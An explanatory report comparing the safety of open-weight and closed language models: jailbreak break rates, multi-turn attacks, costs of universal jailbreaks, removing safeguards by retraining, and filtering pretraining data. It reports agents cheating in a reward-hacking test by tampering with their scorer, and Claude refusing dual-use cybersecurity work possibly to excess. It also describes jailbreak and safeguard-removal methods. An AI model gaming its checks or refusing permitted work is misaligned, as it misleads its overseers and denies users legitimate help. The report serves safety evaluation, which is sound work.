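Many comparisons from 2025 and 2026 test an open model without filters against a closed system with its filters running. Outsiders can seldom turn those filters off, so each tester needs a rule for how to count the requests the filters block.

### Whether a filter's blocks count

On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index that covers 56 models. The company tests closed models through their developers' interfaces and runs open models locally without safety classifiers, to simulate what a motivated attacker could do. This method makes sense for judging the risk of misuse, since such an attacker would switch off an open model's classifiers, but not for comparing safety tuning.

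The index combines four public evaluations (FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA) with AA-Safety-Adversarial, Artificial Analysis's own test of whether models still refuse when users try common jailbreak techniques. It covers harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out matters of judgement, such as bias and manipulation. The company developed the underlying list of risks with Nvidia and Microsoft, which both make models.

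The score is a weighted mean of two rates, with more weight on refusals. In its simplest form, such a score is

score = w × (share of harmful requests refused) + (1 − w) × (share of harmless requests answered)

where w is more than one half. An invented example with w = 2/3 shows how much a filter can add. A bare model that refuses 70% of harmful requests and answers 95% of harmless ones scores 78. Suppose someone adds a filter that blocks 80% of the harmful requests the model would have answered, along with 3% of the harmless ones. The system now refuses 94% of harmful requests and answers 92% of harmless ones, so it scores 93. The model's weights have not changed at all. Artificial Analysis also looks separately at refusals by the model and refusals by the interface, which readers need if they want to judge the model.

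The cloud company Ubicloud uses the opposite rule in its comparison. It leaves out of the calculation any prompts that the provider blocks before they reach the model, and reports them separately. The choice of rule can reverse a ranking, as in these invented results for 100 harmful requests.

| | Closed system | Bare open model |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked by a filter | 60 | 0 |
| Refused by the model | 30 | 80 |
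| Answered | 10 | 20 |
| Refusal rate, blocks counted | 90% | 80% |
| Refusal rate, blocks left out | 75% | 80% |

Ubicloud found that open models match leading closed ones on standard tests, and its rule may have contributed to that result. Leaving out the blocked prompts doesn't isolate the closed model's own behaviour either, because the filter probably catches the most blatant requests, which the model might have refused anyway. In the example, the closed model would have refused between 30 and 90 of the 100 requests without the filter, and an outsider can't tell the exact number.

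An open model allows a cleaner test, because the tester can run the same weights with and without a filter. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the developer's own service and on another company's servers. But the first setup had a filter and reasoning switched on, and the second had neither, so any difference in results could come from the filter, the reasoning or the way each company ran the model. A third run on the second company's servers, with reasoning on and no filter, would have shown how much reasoning mattered.

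### Break rates in the trackers of late 2026

The red-teaming company Gray Swan keeps its test prompts private so that developers can't train on them, though this also prevents outsiders from checking the prompts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Its tests of chemical and biological safeguards use both single prompts and longer conversations, and measure the chance that one attempt succeeds.

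| Closed model, November 2026 | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Gray Swan also runs public contests. In one that ended on 27 November 2026, people attacked 24 models without being told which was which. OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from Nvidia's open family, was the easiest, with 11.4%. These are the two extremes, so the gap between them is not typical of closed and open models. However, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026), an article about how models behave as autonomous agents, reports that open models fared worst overall.

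The tracker's clearest comparison of older and newer releases from the same developer concerns cheating, not refusals. In the reward-hacking test, an agent gets an ordinary task and Gray Swan records how often it cheats, for instance by tampering with the program that scores it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan's rates for two later models, Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon, are much lower, at 18.6% and 8.0%, but the names don't show which of them, if either, is the successor to 3.8 Flash. The Gemini models are also closed, and an agent that cheats less on ordinary tasks may be no better at refusing harmful ones.

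*10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports that, over about a year, open models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax families became riskier in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry before improving, while GPT and Claude models stayed at low risk throughout. The pattern in the open models resembles the setback and recovery that Mitra found in Gemma. But a risk index can rise because models have become more capable, even if they refuse as often as before.

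Open models also differ greatly from one another. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) that the evaluation company Arena tested 15 of them as agents in December 2026. It picked 735 requests involving cyberattacks, fraud or invasion of privacy from 180,000 real conversations. Each model attempted each request five times in a sandbox with no internet connection, and other models judged whether it had helped. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. The rate was 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, 8.4% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash.

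MiniMax's model complied at least once in five tries with 68.3% of requests. If every try had an independent 44.2% chance of working, the figure would have been

1 − (1 − 0.442)⁵ ≈ 95%

The model's failures must therefore have been concentrated on certain requests, which worked repeatedly while others rarely did. Because failures can cluster this way, readers need results for repeated attempts to judge how well a model would resist someone who keeps trying. They can't calculate this from a rate per attempt, such as Gray Swan's.

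Arena also found that in 29.5% of cases the agent refused only after taking some action, a problem that does not arise with ordinary chat. The action may have been harmless, but a judge cannot determine that from the final message alone. Models that began by using a tool went on to comply 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that began with text. Arena has not yet tested closed models this way, so its results cannot show whether they do better.

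Some trackers rank open models above well-known closed ones. In July 2026, *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* from F5, which sells security products, scored Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra at 83.68 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 at 81.13, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 78.47. Anthropic's models ranked highest, with scores above 93.

F5's scores can also change when the model does not. Qwen3.5's score rose from 77.58 to 81.13 after the previous update, which F5 describes as an improvement in the model. Published weights stay the same unless the developer replaces them, so the more likely explanation is a change in the test, variation between runs, or a difference in how the model was hosted. GPT-5.5's score rose by 13 points over the same period. OpenAI could have improved the model or its filters, but some of that rise may have the same cause as Qwen3.5's.

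### One message or a whole conversation

In November 2025, Cisco published *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, a comparison of eight open models. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) sent each model 1,024 single prompts, then had an attacker model hold longer conversations with it and adapt its approach to the answers. Another language model judged whether the attacks had worked.

| Model | Single prompt | Conversation | Increase |
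|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | 4.2 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.70% | 87.02% | 5.2 times |
| Qwen3 32B | 12.70% | 86.18% | 6.8 times |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% | 4.4 times |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% | 8.5 times |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% | 6.5 times |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% | 6.2 times |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.33% | 25.86% | 1.7 times |

The report describes the increase as two- to tenfold, but its figures give a range of 1.7 to 8.5 times. A low attack success rate on single prompts was a poor guide to how well a model would resist attacks over a conversation. Phi-4 and gpt-oss-20b tied for the best result on single prompts, but attacks over a conversation succeeded noticeably more often on Phi-4 than on gpt-oss-20b.

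Chang and colleagues at Cisco suggest that developers' priorities explain the differences, contrasting Google's emphasis on safety with Meta's practice of leaving customers to add their own protections. This is plausible for some of the models, but Gemma is a weak example. It has only 1 billion parameters, far fewer than the others in the table, and may have lost track of what the attacker was leading up to. Deniz and colleagues tested the larger Gemma 3 models as well in aiXamine, and the 27-billion-parameter version resisted jailbreaks about as badly as Llama 3.3 70B.

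Cisco ran the tests with a product it sells and recommends buying professional security tools in its report, so it benefits if open models look unsafe without them. Cisco also warns that repeating the tests may not give the same results.

The 2025 study tested no closed models, so it could not show that open models are more vulnerable to attacks made over long conversations. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 closed models and found that these attacks succeeded between 7.89% and 88.30% of the time, depending on the model. That range is about as wide as the one for open models and overlaps nearly all of it. The two studies used different sets of prompts, so comparing their averages would be misleading, but keeping a model's weights private did not protect it from this kind of attack.

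The two tests also ranked the closed models differently. Gemini 3 Pro's attack success rate rose from 18.10% with single prompts to 73.35% in conversations, and GPT-5.4's rose from 2.74% to 24.68%. The rate fell in conversations for all three of Amazon's Nova models, by almost 35 percentage points for Nova Lite. Someone choosing a model by its single-prompt score could therefore pick one that does badly in conversations or reject one that does well.

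One possible reason that attacks worked less often in conversations, where the attacker has more chances, is that the two tests asked for different things. The single prompts were most successful at eliciting hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, so a model that was lax about profanity could do badly on them and still resist the attacks made in conversation. The conversation results also rest on less evidence, because each model received 2,006 single prompts but took part in only about 97 conversations. Each conversation contained nearly five attacks, but attacks within one conversation are not independent.

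Conley and Chang say they measured the models without the system prompts and filters of a finished product. But they could reach the models only through an interface, where a developer may still apply its own filters. Settings also affect the results. Turning on reasoning in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast lowered its success rate in conversations by 44.83 percentage points. An effect that large could easily obscure the effect of a filter, so the difference in reasoning settings in the Kimi K3 audit is a serious problem.

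### The cost of breaking a system

An attack success rate doesn't reflect how long the attack took to find. The non-profit FAR.AI instead estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than 75% of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemistry or cybersecurity. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and built 1,000 random combinations of them. An experienced red teamer chose another 500 combinations. To save money, the team first tried each combination on a few requests, then tested only the promising ones on the full set of 360.

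| Closed model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 chosen | Cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 58 dollars |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 278 dollars |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than 14,000 dollars |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than 14,000 dollars |

The basic idea behind the cost estimate is

average cost ≈ cost of testing one combination ÷ share of combinations that work

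For Grok, 63 of 1,000 random combinations worked, so an attacker would expect to try about 16 before finding one that works. Those attempts would cost 58 dollars in total, or between 3 and 4 dollars per combination. The team's full calculation also corrects for near-duplicate combinations.

When no combination works, the calculation can give only a minimum. If 0.3% of all combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would miss them all about 5% of the time. A result of zero therefore rules out a high share of working combinations but not a small one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, similarly warns that finding no universal jailbreak in the test does not certify that a model is secure.

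The estimates are probably too high for a skilled attacker. On Grok, 77% of the combinations the red teamer chose were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which they say can be especially effective against the best-defended systems.

The judge's errors are another reason to think the test missed some jailbreaks. Compared with human labels on 600 responses, the judge wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the unsuccessful attacks as successful but missed 23.6% of the successful ones. At that miss rate, a combination that really works on 90% of requests would have a measured success rate of 69%, below the 75% needed to count as universal.

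FAR.AI's results also include an older and a newer model from the same company. The red teamer's combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four domains Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. A single overall score would have hidden the improvement in biology. The developer may have concentrated on that domain, or the improvement may have had another cause.

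The FAR.AI tests covered only closed models. The team notes that an attacker with an open model can interfere directly with how it generates text, while a company hosting its own model can add further layers of defence. Searching for prompts is therefore only one way to attack an open model, and not necessarily the cheapest, so 58 dollars is not the price at which a closed system becomes as easy to misuse as an open one.

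The UK AI Security Institute has measured how many hours it takes to break a model. In a December 2025 talk, Davies described two models released six months apart. The team broke the first in about 10 minutes with a public attack it already knew, and needed more than seven hours for the second. This is real progress, but part of the difference is the time it takes to invent an attack instead of reusing one. Anyone who reused the team's method on the second model would need much less than seven hours.

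The time also depended on the type of harm. With one model, the team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harms, because the developer had put most of its effort into biology. Across companies, the time for the latest models ranged from 30 minutes to five hours. A comparison of open and closed models could therefore find a large gap or almost none, depending on which harm and which company's model it tested.

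The written summary of the talk says that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Davies did not give this figure in the talk or explain how it was calculated. Davies did say that there had been much less progress where attackers can change the weights, since they can remove any safeguard. If the figure includes such attacks, it reflects the attacker's greater access as well as any weakness in the safety tuning. It is not a reliable measure of how much less safety tuning open models have had.

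### The arguments for and against openness

Critics of open models can point to a recent evaluation of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The non-profit SaferAI ran the evaluation, which The Next Web reported in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks, but it refused none of SaferAI's offensive cybersecurity tasks or dual-use biology tasks, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. Claude refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cybersecurity test.

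This is strong evidence that the two differ in which requests they carry out. It is weaker evidence about their safety tuning, because Claude ran on its developer's service, where filters may have blocked some of the tasks. Some of the refusals may also have been excessive, since security professionals do many of the same things as attackers and a system that refuses all such work is less useful to them.

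The critics' other main argument is that nobody can recall published weights. When someone finds a jailbreak for a closed system, the developer can retrain the model or update a filter, and every user gets the change. The developer of an open model can release a safer version, but people who have downloaded the old one can keep using it. This argument would still apply if open and closed models refused harmful requests equally well on the day of release. However, the ability to update a closed model only helps if the developer fixes the problems. The closed model Grok 4.5, for example, repaired one weakness of its predecessor and left others as they were.

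Defenders of open models reply that users can add protections themselves. In August 2026, for example, Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A hospital or bank could put such a filter around an open model and get some of the protection that a closed service provides. Filters address the concern that a responsible organisation might deploy an open model unsafely, but they don't stop criminals, who would leave them off.

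Advocates of open models also argue that openness helps people defend themselves. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a hospital cannot adapt as quickly as a ransomware group, which can change its tactics in a week.

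FAR.AI's own research shows that open models can help both safety researchers and attackers. Timm and colleagues used three open models to check their test requests because closed models often refused to rate them. This helped them find weaknesses in closed systems, which they reported to the developers. They also used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of the dangerous requests and example answers, and someone with worse intentions could have done the same.

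People on both sides often cite the same test results, but their claims call for different comparisons.

| Claim | A fair comparison |
|---|---|
| Developers of open models do weaker safety tuning | Open and closed models, both without filters and with the same prompts and settings |
| Open models are easier to misuse | A closed system with all its protections and an open model run however the attacker likes, with equal time and money for both attacks |
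| Users can make open models safe with filters | An open model with a filter and a closed system, on both harmful and harmless requests |
| Developers can't fix open models after release | The same jailbreak on both, when someone discovers it and again some months later |
| Openness helps defence | What defenders and attackers each achieve with the open model and with the best alternative available to them |

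To test the claim about safety tuning, researchers usually need the closed model's developer to switch off the filters or share a log of what the filters blocked. Artificial Analysis' rule is closer to a test of misuse, but its attacks are fairly simple and it does not let the attacker modify the open model. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* goes further by fine-tuning the company's open gpt-oss for dangerous tasks and comparing the result with other open and closed models. That comparison also addresses how much a new release adds to what attackers can already get.

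The claim about defence is the hardest to test, because a benchmark can't measure whether people were better protected. Researchers could give similar security teams an open model, a closed one or neither, and measure how quickly they find and fix flaws in the same software. They would also have to run the test with people playing the attackers, since a model may speed up attackers more than defenders.

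## Removable safeguards and safety built into pretraining data

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can cheaply undo its safety tuning, so they may not need a jailbreak. A refusal rate describes the model only as its developer released it. A later model may refuse far more often than an older one and still be more dangerous once someone has modified it, because it contains more knowledge. Researchers have therefore tried to measure what a model can do once its refusals are removed. Some developers also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

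### Effective dangerous capability

Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI estimate this by multiplying a model's accuracy on proxy questions by its rate of compliance with dangerous requests. The safety gap is how much that product rises when someone removes the safeguards. The proxy questions come from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They are harmless but cover topics close to dangerous knowledge. The team counts the option with the highest probability, out of four, as the model's answer, so even a model that would refuse gets a score. They measure compliance on a separate set of 1,111 dangerous requests, using a judge model to classify whether each answer complies.

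An invented example compares a small old model with a large new one.

| | Small old model | Large new model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on proxy questions | 40% | 80% |
| Compliance as released | 60% | 3% |
| Compliance without safeguards | 95% | 95% |
| Capability as released | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Capability without safeguards | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Safety gap | 0.14 | 0.74 |

As released, the new model has about a tenth of the old one's effective dangerous capability. Without safeguards it has twice as much.

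Better refusals widen the gap between a model's capability with and without safeguards, while a model with no safety tuning would have a gap near zero because it has no safeguards to remove. Capability without safeguards is therefore a better measure of the risk from a modified model than the gap is.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama 3 models from 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion. The gap grew with size in both families. The Llama models' accuracy on biology rose from about 55% for the smallest to 85% for the largest. Most complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests as released, and with up to 95% after the team removed the safeguards. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, which suggests that Meta's safety tuning had suppressed the knowledge without erasing it.

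Most of the Llama models had an effective capability below 0.05 as released, whatever their size. Llama 3.3 70B, which complied more often, was the exception. A tester who looked only at the released models would have seen little sign that the larger ones carried more risk.

The gap probably grew mainly because larger models contain more knowledge. If compliance had risen from 5% to 95% in both the smallest and the largest Llama, the gap would have been about 0.50 for the smallest and 0.77 for the largest. The five Llama models also came from three releases (3.1, 3.2 and 3.3), so they differed in more than size.

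The measure is a proxy that assumes a model is as accurate on dangerous requests as on harmless questions. Dombrowski and colleagues warn that it could overestimate the danger if this assumption is wrong. Some of the modified models also scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower on open-ended trivia questions, a loss that did not show up in their multiple-choice accuracy.

Guessing causes a different error, because a model that knows nothing should still score about 25% on questions with four options. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so the smallest Llama's 55% may reflect little knowledge. Correcting for guessing can change a comparison considerably. In the invented example, rescaling accuracy so that 25% counts as zero gives the old model 20% and the new one 73%. The new model's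 capability without safeguards is then nearly four times the old one's instead of twice.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI did so before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Besides removing refusals, it trained unreleased copies to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The biology copy could browse the web, and the cybersecurity copy practised on capture-the-flag hacking exercises.

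OpenAI tested whether a skilled attacker could retrain gpt-oss to reach "High" capability, a level in the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. The retrained copies did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model below that level. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the larger gpt-oss model did not reach High in either field.

OpenAI also asked how much releasing gpt-oss would add to what attackers could already get. According to OpenAI's model card, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. The company concluded that gpt-oss might slightly raise the biological capabilities of open models but would not substantially advance them. These results contributed to its decision to release the model.

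This test is much better evidence about misuse than a refusal rate, because OpenAI tested the model in the state a determined attacker would want. But such a test shows only that the worst case is at least as bad as what the testers achieved, as O'Brien and colleagues note of their own attacks. Someone may later find a better way to train gpt-oss for misuse, and OpenAI cannot recall the weights. OpenAI also set the threshold, ran the tests and had an interest in releasing the model.

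Comparing each release with other open models can also hide a cumulative increase. If each of ten releases scores 3 points above the best earlier model, every developer can say that its own release adds little, even though together they add 30 points.

OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pretraining data. That may be one reason the biology copy did not do better, but there is no unfiltered version of gpt-oss to compare it with. O'Brien and colleagues trained models both with and without a filter.

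### Filtering dangerous text out of pretraining data

Safety tuning lowers the compliance rate in FAR.AI's formula, and filtering is meant to lower the accuracy. If the large new model in the example had never been trained on the dangerous material and scored only 30% on the proxy questions, its capability without safeguards would be 0.29, less than the small old model's 0.38.

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, removed most of the text on one subject from the pretraining data of some models, a much larger change than the ordinary differences between data recipes. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The models trained on filtered and unfiltered data had the same design and the same amount of training text.

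The filter had up to two stages:

1. A program looked for terms from a list that a language model had drawn up from 24,453 documents on potentially dangerous biology. More than 90% of documents had too few of these terms to need another look.
2. A small classifier read the rest and decided which ones to remove.

The strong filter removed every document that the first filtering step caught, without using the classifier. This was about 8% of the main pretraining data and 9% of the data for a short final training stage. The weak filter treated the main data the same way but used the classifier on the final-stage data, removing about 5% of it. The two-step filtering process used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

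To make guessing harder, the team dropped biology questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a stricter version of the test, the team presented each option separately and checked which one the model gave the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and the team saw no loss in their unrelated knowledge or common sense.

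The filtered models also resisted retraining. O'Brien and colleagues trained them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, and the models' scores stayed low. This was more than ten times as much retraining as the best post-training safeguards could withstand. One of these safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a model so that harmful material disrupts its internal processing. Even retraining on unrelated, harmless text quickly made circuit breaking fail, but the same retraining did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

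O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and an attacker who can run that can probably run a longer one. They think finding good text to train on would be harder. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and producing truly dangerous material would probably take more expertise.

The models were also fairly weak. The team stopped training when the unfiltered model passed 50% on the standard biology test, only slightly above the 46% it is possible to score by always choosing the longest answer. A larger model might piece together more of the subject from text the filter missed. None of the models had chat training, so the study measured their knowledge rather than how they would respond to a dangerous request.

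### What filtering cannot do

Filtering pretraining data cannot stop a model from using information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and asked them with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well when given the passage. An agent that can search the web could find such passages. The researchers reply that a person with the same search tool could also find them, so the model may add little. That seems right for a simple fact, but a model could save an attacker a lot of time by explaining a technical paper or combining several.

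Circuit breaking made the filtered models much worse at using the passages. No combination of defences withstood retraining and a supplied passage together.

Filtering also seems to work poorly against harmful behaviour that needs no special knowledge. Earlier researchers had filtered toxic and generally harmful text out of pretraining data, but after safety tuning, the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested one such set of models and found that filtering did not consistently make them harder to retrain for harm. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for tendencies like insulting people or agreeing to harmful requests. If so, filtering would do little against many of the requests in a test like HarmBench, because a model needs no rare knowledge to write a threatening message.

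The team also tried adding false documents about dangerous biology to mislead the model. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' test scores.

A model may also work out dangerous information from safe text. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, studied this in an invented medical world where made-up drugs, alone or in pairs, lead to outcomes such as lower blood pressure or heart failure. They counted a statement that a drug causes heart failure as safe, because patients need to know about side effects, but they counted it as harmful to name a drug when asked for something that causes heart failure.

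The filter removed every statement that went in the harmful direction, from a bad outcome to its cause. The model still learned the facts from cause to outcome and could reverse them. It refused direct requests, but when an attacker wrote the start of its answer, it gave the correct harmful information 30.6% of the time.

Removing every mention of a bad outcome brought the attack's success rate close to zero. It also cut accuracy on legitimate questions from about 73% to 54%, partly because some were about side effects the model had never read about. Real filters involve a similar trade-off. The WMDP questions are harmless, so a model that cannot answer them looks safer on the test but is less useful to a virologist.

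### Adding safety reflections to pretraining data

Li and colleagues kept unsafe text in the pretraining data and taught the model to recognise it. They divided the text into passages of up to about 100 words, and a small classifier labelled each one safe or unsafe. They placed the label, which they call a safety reflection, straight after the passage. An end-of-text marker followed every unsafe label, so the model learned to stop there. In post-training, they added the same kind of labels to the example answers.

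The main models had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens. Li and colleagues compared models trained with the reflections in pretraining, post-training, both or neither. Even the model without reflections had ordinary safety tuning. The table shows how often attacks produced an unsafe answer. The optimised-string attack used two sets of harmful requests, DirectHarm4 and AdvBench.

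| Where the reflections were | Optimised string, DirectHarm4 | Optimised string, AdvBench | Attacker writes the start of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 21.2% | 35.7% | 64.2% |
| Pretraining only | 22.4% | 60.2% | 65.5% |
| Post-training only | 4.9% | 7.4% | 17.7% |
| Both | 2.9% | 1.6% | 7.5% |

This experiment crosses reflections in pretraining with reflections in post-training, much as Anthropic's study crossed model size with safety method. Reflections in pretraining alone did not help, and the model did much worse on AdvBench with them. Most of the improvement came from reflections in post-training. When the attacker wrote the start of the answer, adding reflections to pretraining as well cut the remaining attack success rate by more than half.

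Li and colleagues report only one result for each combination, so chance in training could explain the smaller differences. However, including reflections in both pretraining and post-training also worked better than including them only in post-training at three other model sizes, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. The model trained with reflections in both stages did not become noticeably more cautious with harmless requests, and its general knowledge score was within a point of the ordinary model's.

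These results depend on the developer keeping the weights. Li and colleagues also tested retraining, first as a service run by the developer, who could add some safety examples and control how the model ran. After retraining on harmful examples in this setting, the model gave unsafe answers 7.0% of the time. Without the developer's protections, as with open weights, it did so 79.5% of the time. Even retraining on harmless mathematics problems raised the rate of unsafe answers from zero to 20.75%.

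Reflections therefore failed in the situation where filtering did best. The two studies used different models, attacks and measures, so their figures are not comparable, but the explanation by O'Brien and colleagues fits both results. Retraining can change a behaviour such as stopping, even if the model learned it early, whereas an attacker who wants to restore missing knowledge has to supply it.

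### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot announced that it had removed cyberattack-related material from the training data of a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model with about 3 trillion parameters. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), the company did not want its open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability.

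Moonshot did not filter the original pretraining data. The new model uses the same base as its predecessor, Kimi K3 (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot noticed that the new model's hacking ability rose with further training, and traced the rise to security material in mid-training, which continues pretraining on more selective data, and in reinforcement learning. It removed the material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

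Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, which gives an agent three attempts to exploit a recently disclosed flaw in real software. Constantin (2026) reports the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

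The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. It also moved Kimi from above DeepSeek's open model to below it, which matters for a company whose aim is not to extend the frontier. But it reversed only about a sixth of the increase since Kimi K3.

One likely reason is that finding and exploiting a flaw depends heavily on understanding code, a skill Moonshot wanted to keep. Hacking may be more like the invented medical world, where the model could work out harmful answers from safe facts, than like the specialised biology that O'Brien and colleagues removed. The base model may also have learned about security in its original pretraining. A version with the same material removed from every stage of training would help separate these explanations. Moonshot's comparison also doesn't show how quickly someone could restore the lost ability by retraining the published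 weights.

The comparison is still unusually informative because Moonshot tested versions of one model with and without the data. Someone who had only the two public releases would see the hacking score rise from 33.3% to 81% and could not tell that removing the data had lowered it. Refusal tests like Arena's would not reveal it either, because they measure how often a model agrees to help, not how well it can hack.

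## How to design a comparison that supports a causal claim

Moonshot could measure the effect of removing security material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training because it had versions trained with and without that material to compare. Outsiders who want to know whether better safety tuning made a later open model safer than an older one need a similar comparison, and they usually have to build it themselves. Before sending any prompts, they make many of the choices that determine whether the result can support a causal claim.

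### State the claim

"The later model is safer" can mean several things, and each calls for a different test.

| Claim | What the tester has to compare |
|---|---|
| The later model gives fewer harmful responses | The two released models under the same conditions |
| Post-training did more for the later model | Each base model with its own chat version |
| The newer tuning recipe works better | Both recipes on the same base models |
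| The newer recipe works better in general | Both recipes on many base models, with several training runs of each |

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, which the tester should define in advance. The definition needs to cover which responses count as a success, which harmful requests matter, and what the attacker can do. One such quantity is the chance that a single message, from someone who can only send text, gets usable help with fraud. Attack studies often compare rates that estimate different quantities, which Chouldechova and colleagues liken to comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another.

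Many studies don't define attack success themselves. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?* and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 gave no definition, and most of the rest took one from an earlier paper or left it to the judge model.

Wan and colleagues distinguish between whether the model did what the request asked and whether the result could cause harm. A definition of a harmful response has to address both. Their rule depends on the type of request. For weapons or hacking, a response counts as harmful if it gives steps towards the goal, even if those steps would not fully work. For fake news, it counts only if it could plausibly cause harm, so an obvious joke does not. Other testers may prefer a different rule, but they should write it down before they see any responses. The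 choice can greatly affect the results, as Mitra found when a stricter count nearly erased Gemma 2's lead over Gemma 1.

### Choose the models

To support a causal claim, researchers need to choose models because they differ in only one respect. Maple and colleagues' selection method for the MLCommons benchmark is a good way to survey the models people use, but it doesn't meet this requirement. They ranked the chat models available from one hosting company by the previous month's downloads and took at most one per developer in each of two size classes.

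The best design is a crossed grid like Anthropic's, here with the old and new tuning each applied to both the old and new base models. The attack success rates in this example are invented.

| | Old tuning | New tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Old base | 40% | 18% |
| New base | 33% | 10% |

Between the two released models, the rate falls from 40% to 10%. With all four models, a tester can split those 30 points in two ways:

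tuning changes first: 40 − 18 = 22 points from tuning, then 18 − 10 = 8 from the base

base changes first: 40 − 33 = 7 points from the base, then 33 − 10 = 23 from tuning

Neither order is more correct, so the tester averages the results from both. This attributes (22 + 23) ÷ 2 = 22.5 points to tuning and (8 + 7) ÷ 2 = 7.5 points to the base.

The two orders agree closely here because the new tuning helps both bases about equally. Suppose instead that the middle two rates were 35% for the old base with new tuning and 38% for the new base with old tuning. Either change alone would then do very little, and nearly all the improvement would come from combining them. Yet the averages would be 16.5 points for tuning and 13.5 for the base, which suggests that each change helps moderately. Testers should therefore publish all four rates as well as the averages.

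The "base" in this example covers everything determined before post-training, including the model's size, its pretraining data and random variation in the pretraining run. Separating their effects requires more models. Adding a third factor with two settings, such as size, doubles the number of models from four to eight, and each factor's effect is then averaged over the six possible orders of changing the three factors.

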